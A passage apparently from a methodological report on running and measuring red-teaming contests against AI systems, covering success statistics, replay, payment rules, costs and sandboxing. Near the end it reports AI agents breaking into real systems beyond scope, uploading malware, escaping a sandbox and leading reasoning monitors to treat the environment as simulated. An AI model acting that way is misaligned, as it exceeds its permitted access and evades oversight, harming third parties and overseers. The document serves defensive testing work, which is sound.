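With a reduction that large, the standard error on Libratus's 91-point rise would have been about 25 instead of 81, small enough to show that the rise was real. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because averaging over the last cards had already removed some of the luck. A perfect correction for luck still wouldn't have shown whether Libratus had improved or the players had tired.

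The position estimates also let an evaluator skew the results, perhaps unintentionally. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) chose the estimates for Pluribus's published hands after seeing the results. One choice made all 14 players, including Pluribus, appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Other choices made Pluribus appear to have won, or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance. Kim and Sandholm therefore insist that evaluators fix the estimates before they see any data.

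A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so an attack may succeed by luck. A tester can reduce the effect of luck by sending a successful attack to 50 fresh copies of the target and recording how often it works.

### Success over time

The simplest measure for a changing contest is the success rate in each session, along with the number of attempts and which attackers took part. This rate can fall even when neither side has changed, and an organiser could mistake the fall for a target that is getting stronger. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, half are hard, with a 5% chance, and attackers stop working on a task once they succeed. The success rate is 27.5% on the first attempt, 20.5% on the second and 14.8% on the third, only because more of the easy tasks drop out.

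Time to first success avoids the problem if the organiser counts the attackers who never succeed. In a contest with ten attackers, for example, two might succeed after 4 hours and three might quit after 6 hours without succeeding. One of the remaining five might succeed after 10 hours, with the other four still trying when the contest ends after 20 hours.

The three successful attackers took 6 hours on average, but that ignores everyone the target resisted. Reporting that 3 of 10 succeeded isn't right either, because it treats the three who left early as if they had tried for 20 hours. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each attacker's record for as long as it lasts. The estimated chance that the target is still unbroken at time *t* is

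*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every time up to *t* at which someone succeeded,

where *d* is the number who succeeded at that moment and *n* the number still trying just before it. Here *S*(20) = (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/5) = 0.64, so an attacker who kept going for 20 hours would have about a 36% chance of success. The method assumes that those who left would have done as well as those who stayed. If the weakest attackers gave up first, 36% is too high.

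The same calculation works for repairs. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) uses it to study how long flaws in the Linux operating system remain unfixed, including those still open when the study ended. In a contest, it could measure how long the operator takes to patch a flaw.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in strategies instead of hours. An automated attacker tried to get AI agents to carry out harmful tasks, using up to ten strategies per task and ten messages per strategy. The measure adds up the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded within one strategy, within two, and so on up to ten. If the attacker succeeds on half the tasks with its first strategy and never succeeds on the rest, the total is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If it succeeds on the same half only with its tenth strategy, the total is 0.5.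 The attack success rate is 50% in both cases, but the second agent takes far more work to break.

They also estimated how a change of conditions affects the chance that the next strategy succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. Against the model Qwen3-Next, for example, that chance was 0.44 to 0.74 times as high in Telugu as in English. An organiser could use this method to compare a target before and after a patch, with new attackers for each version so that experience doesn't distort the result.

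Time is an especially useful measure when every target eventually fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes finding universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, so the success rate would have been 100% throughout. For one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, unlocking such answers took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

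The comparison covers only two systems, in one of the best-defended areas. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences, and found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The hours needed also depend on the attacker's skill, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

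Even the hours participants spend have to be estimated. For Anthropic's bounty, Sharma and colleagues divided time into short intervals and counted a participant as active in any interval with at least one message to the model. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey. People may overstate their hours, and an evening spent planning without sending a message would count as zero hours.

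### Every version against every attacker

Session scores and times can't show which side changed. To find out, an organiser can save a copy of the target and of each automated attacker after every session, then test every saved attacker against every saved target. The success rates below are invented.

| | Attacker after session 1 | Attacker after session 2 | Attacker after session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
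| Original target | 50% | 55% | 35% |
| Target after first patch | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Target after second patch | 5% | 10% | 50% |

During the contest, the organiser would have seen only the diagonal, where the success rate is always 50%, so nothing seems to change. The first column shows that the first patch stopped the first attacker and that the second patch didn't undo this. The bottom row shows that the attacker had to change a great deal to succeed again. The third attacker does worse than the first against the original target, so it has become more specialised, like the attacker that Wang and colleagues retrained against a repaired KataGo.

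Both sides stay frozen within each cell, so ordinary error bars are valid again, as long as every attempt starts from the same saved state. With 400 attempts per cell, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points.

The work grows quickly, because ten versions and ten attackers make 100 cells. In *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023) describe a way to reduce it for later versions. They fill in a table for a few programs, then choose a small set of tests whose weighted results stay close to those of the full set, even for the programs that are hardest to judge. They tried this on computer poker results and a racing game. They warn against choosing only the strongest opponents, because in complicated games A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. For new programs, the results are guaranteed to stay close only if the programs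 resemble mixtures of those in the table, and the method can't choose an attacker that nobody has saved.

An organiser can't rerun a human attacker in their original state, but can save the messages they sent and use frozen replay to check whether a patch stops those attacks. The organiser should also replay the attacks against the old version, because an attack that worked once may not work every time. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same model, the attacks worked only about two thirds of the time. If a patch had no effect, an attack with that success rate would still fail on a single try about a third of the time, but it would fail five times in a row only about 0.4% of the time.

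Replaying earlier attacks can't show how the patched target would do against someone who adapts to it. For that, the organiser needs attackers who have taken no part in the contest and whose methods the operator hasn't seen. At the end of the contest, the organiser randomly assigns each of them to attack either the original target or the final one, and gives them all the same amount of time. If those attacking the final target do worse, the repairs have probably helped against more than the attacks that prompted them. Each group should have several attackers, because a single one might be unusually good or bad.

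### Was it the defence that stopped the attack?

A defence often consists of a filter in front of a model that can also refuse by itself. When an attack fails, an ordinary success rate doesn't show which of them stopped it, or whether the attack was any good. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that assesses these questions separately.

In each round, an attacking program writes a message, and a defending program may block it, rewrite it or edit the model's reply. If the defence blocks the message, the platform still sends it to the model and scores the answer, without showing that answer to the attacker. The score shows what the attack would have achieved without the block. The model also holds fake secrets, such as invented account numbers, so the scorer can distinguish a leak of these secrets from details the model made up in its reply.

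The platform records whether the defence blocked the message, the defence changed the reply, the model refused unaided, or the attack succeeded. In one 30-round run, the model refused all 30 attacks unaided, so a deliberately minimal defence had a defence rate of 1.000 without blocking anything. Counting only the attacks that the defence stopped, its score was 0.000. A second run with a different model gave the same result.

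This stricter score can also mislead, because a defence that blocked every message, including harmless ones, would get 1.000 on both measures. The undelivered answers show whether the blocked attacks would have done any harm, but an organiser would still have to send ordinary requests to find out how many the defence wrongly blocks.

The choice of model mattered more than the defence. With the same attacker and the same weak defence, attacks succeeded in 70% of rounds against a small Mistral model and in none against what was probably Gemini 2.5 Pro. The platform hadn't recorded which models it was using, so Shen and colleagues identified them from logs afterwards, with weaker evidence for Gemini than for the Mistral model. A defence's score applies only to the model it was protecting, and testing a defence on a model that refuses everything can't establish whether the defence works.

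They also repeated one pairing three times, and the results illustrate the problem with assuming that rounds are independent. Each run had 30 rounds, and the attacker succeeded 6 times in the first run, never in the second, and 6 times in the third. If all 90 rounds had been independent with the same chance of success, there would have been only about a 4% chance of a run with no successes among the three. The rounds probably influenced one another, since the attacker received hints based on earlier rounds. Treating the 90 rounds as separate trials gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, while treating the three runs as the trials gives 6.7. The larger figure is more realistic, though three runs are too few to estimate it precisely. Most of the other results come from single runs.

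### Estimating what nobody has found

After a long contest, the organiser will want to know how much the attackers missed. The Good–Turing estimate, a method from ecology, gives a partial answer. Suppose attackers have succeeded 200 times, and 12 of those successes are each the only one of their kind. Only those 12 would be new to someone who had seen the other 199 successes, so about 12/200, or 6%, of further successes should be of a new kind.

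*STADS* (2018) applies this to fuzzing, the testing of software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In one test, the estimated chance that the next input would reveal new behaviour was 7 in a million after twelve hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. A tester can use such figures to decide when to stop.

The 6% is a share of future successes, so it could come from one remaining weakness or from hundreds of very rare ones, and it doesn't measure how serious they are. It also depends on what counts as a kind. Treating all the ring attacks on KataGo as one kind would suggest that almost nothing remained to be found, while separating them by size and position would suggest that many kinds did. Counting every difference in wording as a separate kind would give 100% for the attacks that Jain and colleagues collected, since no two successful inputs against the same target were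 identical.

With only 200 successes, the guaranteed precision is poor. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the error for *N* independent samples. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is off by no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*N*).

For 200 successes and 95% confidence, this is 36 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only that the true share is below about 42%. The error is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing that it is at most five points would take more than 10,000 successes.

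Testers also tend to check the estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary bound too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound on the chance that a system's next run, successful or not, reveals a new kind of failure. This bound stays valid however often the tester checks it.

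Their method works like a bet against the claim that this chance is still at least, say, 10%. In a simple version, a gambler's money grows by 5% after each run with nothing new and shrinks by 45% after each new kind of failure. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. Reaching that amount is therefore good evidence that the claim is false. The gambler gets there after 62 runs if nothing new appears, and each new kind of failure adds about 13 runs. The full method averages over many sizes of bet and many starting times.

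Li and colleagues used records of real coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, and needed 3,045 runs on average to show that the chance was below 10%. When a language model did most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 runs, but the total number of runs rose to 8,943.

All these estimates assume that the future will resemble the past, and a co-adaptive contest gives three reasons why it may not:

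- **Patches.** If the operator repairs every kind of weakness behind the 200 successes, all further successes will be of a new kind. The true share jumps from about 6% to 100%, though successes may become much rarer.
- **Copying.** When one attacker finds a good template and others reuse it, the number of successes rises but the number of one-offs doesn't. The estimate falls even though nobody has searched anywhere new.
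- **Better attackers.** *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources than the tester, using tools that are no more efficient.

Li and colleagues can correct for a change in the mix of tasks if they know exactly how it changed, but nobody knows this about an attacker who is looking for something new. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because earlier trials then contain no information about later ones.

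An organiser can still use these estimates on a frozen copy of the target if an automated attacker starts every run from the same saved state. Each whole run then counts as one trial, and the count must restart after every patch.

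## How should such a contest be run on a current AI system?

The organiser should settle the rules before the first session, because changing a rule halfway through makes early and late results hard to compare. The organiser should also decide what failure the attackers will look for before choosing them, since that determines who is suitable.

### What counts as a failure

A usable definition of a successful attack names an action and where to look for it, such as sending a planted secret in an email to an outside address. Dziemian and colleagues used two judges in most of their scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as how well it hid the attack. An attack passed only with scores above 7, a threshold the researchers took from earlier contests and didn't tune on their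 own data. A program's verdict is easier to defend, so an organiser should use a model as judge only where a program can't check the result.

Programs also miscount successes. Jain and colleagues found 108 successes in 945 battles with their main check, and 152 with a broader one that searched the whole output for protected text. In one scenario, the filter meant to exclude refusals matched a word in the protected email address, so it could hide real leaks. The broader check wrongly counted cases where the target only repeated text the attacker had supplied. People should therefore read every recorded success and a random sample of failures during a trial run.

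The contest should define a solution by its outcome and allow any method. In the ten-day contest Bozdemir and colleagues describe, some teams solved the last challenge without using the feature the designers had expected them to exploit, and the organisers accepted those solutions.

### Who attacks, and what they can see

Giving attackers generous access helps them find weaknesses faster, but it overstates how easily a stranger would succeed. Dziemian and colleagues showed attackers the whole conversation up to the point of attack and told them exactly which action to trigger. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of that kind. The LLMail-Inject contest hid the assistant's replies. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025), a grand prize winner objects to this because a real attacker would test on their own account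 first. This is a good reason to show full replies whenever the public can buy the product. The organiser can still hide the filter settings and the model's name.

People can try strategies that an AI attacker has learned to refuse, but skilled people are scarce. Gray Swan's chief executive said that attacks on agents now require more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do them (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, which suggests choosing attackers by a short qualifying test rather than by their job.

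Automated attackers are cheap to run, and an organiser can reset them. Jain and colleagues ran 945 battles in about 104 hours of total running time, or under seven minutes each. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises a study by Stanford and Gray Swan in which purpose-built agents outperformed most human professionals at breaking into real networks, at a fraction of the cost.

Combining human participants with AI agents is usually best, because real attackers will use AI too. Gray Swan banned automation in its 2025 contest, but its current rules allow AI agents if a person directs each one. In Gray Swan's *Machine in the Middle*, participants worked alone in some scenarios and guided an AI agent in others, so the organisers could measure how much the agent helped.

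### Sessions, records and sharing

Fixed sessions make attackers' efforts comparable. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, the median team took 13.6 hours from the opening to reach its first solution, but only about 19 minutes from when it first launched a challenge. The 13.6 hours mostly reflect when people were free. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes a contest in which Claude finished 30th of 161 teams after the researcher in charge started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have finished 22nd if it had started on time.

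Long sessions suit an attacker who is close to a breakthrough, while short ones limit fatigue. Four-hour sessions, each with a break and followed by at least two free days, are a reasonable compromise. The free days also avoid the daily schedule that may have worn down the poker professionals.

Attackers should normally see the target's reply and whether the attempt succeeded. The limit on attempts must include those they never submit for judging, because otherwise they could practise without using up any of their limit. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants made about 272,000 attempts but submitted only 67,634 of them for judging.

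The organiser should save every message, reply, action, model version and patch. Jain and colleagues didn't save the target's replies in their replay experiment, so nobody can rescore them with a better check.

Sharing attacks between sessions speeds up the search and resembles what real attackers do, but it means that attackers can't be treated as separate trials. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* required participants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the event. A company that mainly wants to find faults quickly should encourage sharing, while a contest that compares conditions should forbid it.

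### Patching, stopping and the final test

If the operator can patch at any moment, the contest measures how fast the operator responds. But attackers may face several versions in one afternoon, and when an attack fails, they can't tell whether the idea was bad or the target had changed. If the operator patches only between sessions, attackers face a single version in each session, but a known exploit keeps working until the session ends. That is acceptable in a simulation but not on a live product.

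A contest can stop on a date, after a number of attempts or when the money runs out. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) describes a bounty that would end after two weeks or once attackers had claimed $1 million. Capping the payout limits the cost but gives the weakest target the shortest contest. If results will be compared, every attacker should have the same number of sessions and attempts, and the contest should stop early only if something dangerous happens.

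Afterwards, new attackers should test both the original target and the repaired one on new tasks, since the operator has spent weeks looking at the old ones. Sculley and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should value a repeatable procedure with fresh tasks above a fixed test that anyone can reproduce.

### An illustrative plan

The plan below is an invented example. The target is an AI agent that handles email and payments for a fictional company. The plan has four arms, each with its own copy of the target.

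| | Returning attackers, who keep their history | Newcomers, who have no history |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | The same 6 people in all 5 sessions | 6 new people in each session |
| Patched target | The same 6 people in all 5 sessions | 6 new people in each session |

To compare attackers who keep what they learned with attackers who don't, the organiser has some return and replaces the others between sessions, since people can't forget on request. Everyone can learn within a session, but only the returning attackers bring that experience to the next one. The organiser can use a qualifying test on an unrelated system to spread the strongest people evenly across the arms.

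The five sessions fall on days 1, 4, 8, 11 and 15. Each person makes 40 attempts per session, for 1,200 attempts per arm and 4,800 overall. The final test on day 18 uses 24 new people, who also get 40 attempts each. Eight attack the original target, and eight attack each of the two repaired versions. The plan needs 96 attackers and 5,760 attempts in total.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
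| Returning attackers and newcomers, fixed target | How much it helps to come back |
| Fixed and patched targets, returning attackers | Whether repairs hold off people who follow them |
| Fixed and patched targets, newcomers | Whether repairs also stop people without that experience |
| Experience gap on the fixed target and on the patched one | Whether repairs remove the advantage of experience |
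| Original and repaired versions in the final test | Whether repairs stop attackers the operator has never seen |

Suppose that in the fifth session returning attackers succeed in 12% of attempts on the fixed target and 5% on the patched one, while newcomers succeed in 4% on both. Experience triples the success rate on the fixed target, and the patches remove most of that advantage. But the patches don't lower the newcomers' success rate, so they have probably blocked the tricks the returning attackers had learned without making the agent more robust in general.

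This plan could detect only large effects. If five of the six returning attackers broke the fixed target and one of six broke the patched one, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Each patched arm also has only one team of engineers, so an unusually good team could explain the result. AI attackers could repeat the comparison on the fixed target many times, as Jain and colleagues did on a small scale when they removed the attacker's history. Repeating the patched arms would also require automated repair.

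### What it would cost

The estimate below assumes that all experts cost $150 an hour. The hours for engineers, builders and judges are also assumptions. The prize fund is $40,000, the same as in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers, five sessions | 480 | $72,000 |
| Attackers, final test | 96 | $14,400 |
| Two engineers for each patched arm | 160 | $24,000 |
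| Building and sealing the environment | 200 | $30,000 |
| Judging and appeals | 48 | $7,200 |
| Prizes | – | $40,000 |
| Total | 984 | $187,600 |

That is about $33 per attempt. Dziemian and colleagues paid about 15 cents per attempt in prizes, or $86 per participant, because most of the work was unpaid. An open contest therefore collects attacks much more cheaply. But volunteers come and go as they like, and this plan requires people to join their assigned arm and, in two arms, to return four times.

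A one-shot test with the same budget would still need an environment and judges. The remaining $150,400 would buy about 1,000 hours of expert time. At the plan's pace of six minutes per attack, experts could prepare about 10,000 attacks and try each one once.

The contest may not find more failures. In the battles that Jain and colleagues ran, 3 of 945 first attempts (0.3%) succeeded, compared with 108 of all 13,189 attempts (0.8%). At those rates, the one-shot test would produce about 32 successes and the contest about 47. The first rate is based on only three successes, and human attackers may do better or worse. The one-shot test would also cover more tasks and give a more precise estimate for one version. The main reason to pay for the contest is to learn what effect experience and repairs have, which 10,000 separate attempts can't show.

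### Why attackers hold back discoveries

Suppose an exploit earns an attacker 100 points in each session where it is used. Over ten sessions, it earns 1,000 points if the operator never patches it. If the operator has a 50% chance of patching it after each use, the expected number of uses is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or almost exactly 2, and the exploit earns about 200 points. The attacker therefore has good reason to hide how it works.

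An attacker who waits until the eighth session to use the exploit still expects 175 points, only 25 fewer than by using it immediately. They may accept that loss if an early patch would also close related exploits they are still developing. Meanwhile, the operator loses seven sessions in which to make repairs.

Attackers lose more by waiting when they have rivals. If there is also a 10% chance after each session that someone else's discovery leads to a patch, using the exploit at once is worth about 182 points, while waiting until the eighth session is worth only about 79. The organiser can further discourage waiting by booking attackers for more sessions than necessary and not telling them which will be the last.

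The payment rule matters as well. Gray Swan's 2025 contest combined several.

| Payment | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| By points | $45,000 in pools, shared among successful attacks | Shows how widely an attack works | Rewards reusing and hiding a good exploit |
| By first report | $300 for the first person to break every task in a weekly round on one model | Rewards early disclosure | People who come second earn nothing, so they may stop looking |
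| By novelty | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most distinct cases of needless refusal | Rewards searching in new places | Someone must decide what is new |

Gray Swan limited reuse by counting only one success per person for each task and model, though the same text could still earn money on several models. To encourage reporting, the payment for the first report must exceed what the attacker could earn by keeping the exploit secret. In the example, that is over 200 points if the operator patches often and over 1,000 if it never patches.

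Novelty prizes often depend on judges' taste. In Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest, a panel awarded four prizes of $250 for the most interesting attacks. A contest with patches can use a more objective rule and count an attack as new if it beats a version of the system that stops every earlier attack. For the fixed target, the organiser can check this on a private patched copy.

It is probably best to pay all participants for their time, plus a large sum for the first complete report of each new exploit. Anyone who independently finds the same exploit in the same session should get a smaller sum, because the organiser can use these reports to judge how easy the exploit is to find. Other repeat reports should earn nothing.

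Outside offers can still undermine the scheme. OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical vulnerabilities in its main products, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Many tricks that only fool a model may not qualify. But an attacker who finds a serious software flaw would be foolish to give up the bounty for a $300 prize, so the rules should let participants claim both.

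### What can go wrong

Patches may stop only the contest's own attackers, as happened with KataGo. The operator therefore shouldn't see the final attacks or know who will make them, and nobody should patch the target during the final test.

A patch can also make the target less useful. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph that reduced attacks, but they checked ordinary requests on only ten topics. Judges rated 22 of 30 replies helpful before the change and 23 of 30 after it, a sample too small to rule out a substantial loss. Retries can also hide damage. In their open competition, one team's system passed 70.8% of ordinary tasks on the first attempt but 89.6% when allowed up to three. Before a patch goes live, an organiser should require the patched system to pass a few hundred ordinary tasks on the first attempt.

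A company may change a model without changing its name or telling customers. Jain and colleagues couldn't verify which revisions they had tested. The organiser should ask the provider for a fixed version and send the same set of messages at the start and end of every session. Replies vary by chance, so the organiser should look for a shift across the whole set. A sudden change in both fixed-target arms could also mean that the model has changed.

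Many attackers take little or no part. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues describe, 287 of the 504 people who registered solved nothing, though some may have tried and failed. A low success rate means little if half the attackers are idle, so organisers should pay for attendance, recruit reserves and report how many attempts each person made. Plotting success by hour within each session can help show whether attackers are getting tired.

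### Keeping agents away from real systems

The most serious danger comes from AI agents that can run commands. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. All four prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

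In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

Checking the records afterwards is not enough. Anthropic's first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. An organiser also cannot rely on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested such monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

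Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for testers. An organiser could apply them in this order:

1. Seal the environment so that it can reach only the model's own interface, and check this before every run.
2. Under close supervision, ask the model to try to escape, and repair any way out.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution.
4. State which systems and actions are allowed. Write "You should not access the internet", which is an instruction, and not "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
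5. Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it leaves the permitted area.

The third rule is a problem for a co-adaptive contest, because a successful patch may leave the attacker with no solution. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when they can't complete a task. An organiser should therefore tell the attacking agent that "no way in found" is an acceptable answer, and stop it when its attempts run out. Fictional companies also need names and web addresses that nobody owns.

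A sealed environment may still have flaws. Firerun reports that OpenAI models escaped from one in July 2026 by combining eight or nine previously unknown vulnerabilities and leaving through a permitted network route. A contest with strong attacking agents needs a second barrier around the sealed environment and someone on duty who can shut everything down.

### When a short test is enough

A short test is better when the operator wants to know whether a known attack still works, or whether a small update has brought back an old fault. It is also better when the company will replace the system before a contest could finish, because the results would apply to a version nobody uses any more. The plan above takes 18 days, plus preparation and analysis.

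If a short test finds many failures, the operator should fix them before running a longer contest. If the attacker wins every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the undefended Zero Energy network, a longer contest can't add much until the target is harder.

Some systems give an attacker little chance to learn. With a program that sorts incoming letters, for example, the sender may never see the result. If attackers also can't buy a copy to practise on, a large set of varied attacks matches the real threat more closely than a contest with full feedback.

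When the choice is unclear, the operator can run a cheap trial with automated attackers, giving only half of them a record of their earlier attempts. Jain and colleagues used 72 battles for this comparison, which would take about eight hours at their average speed. The trial should include several attacking models, since some learn much better than others. If attackers with a history do clearly better, a longer contest is justified, provided that real attackers can also return and a failure would be serious. If history makes no difference, the case for paying people to come back is weaker, though the Go attack shows that some exploits take far longer than a day to find.
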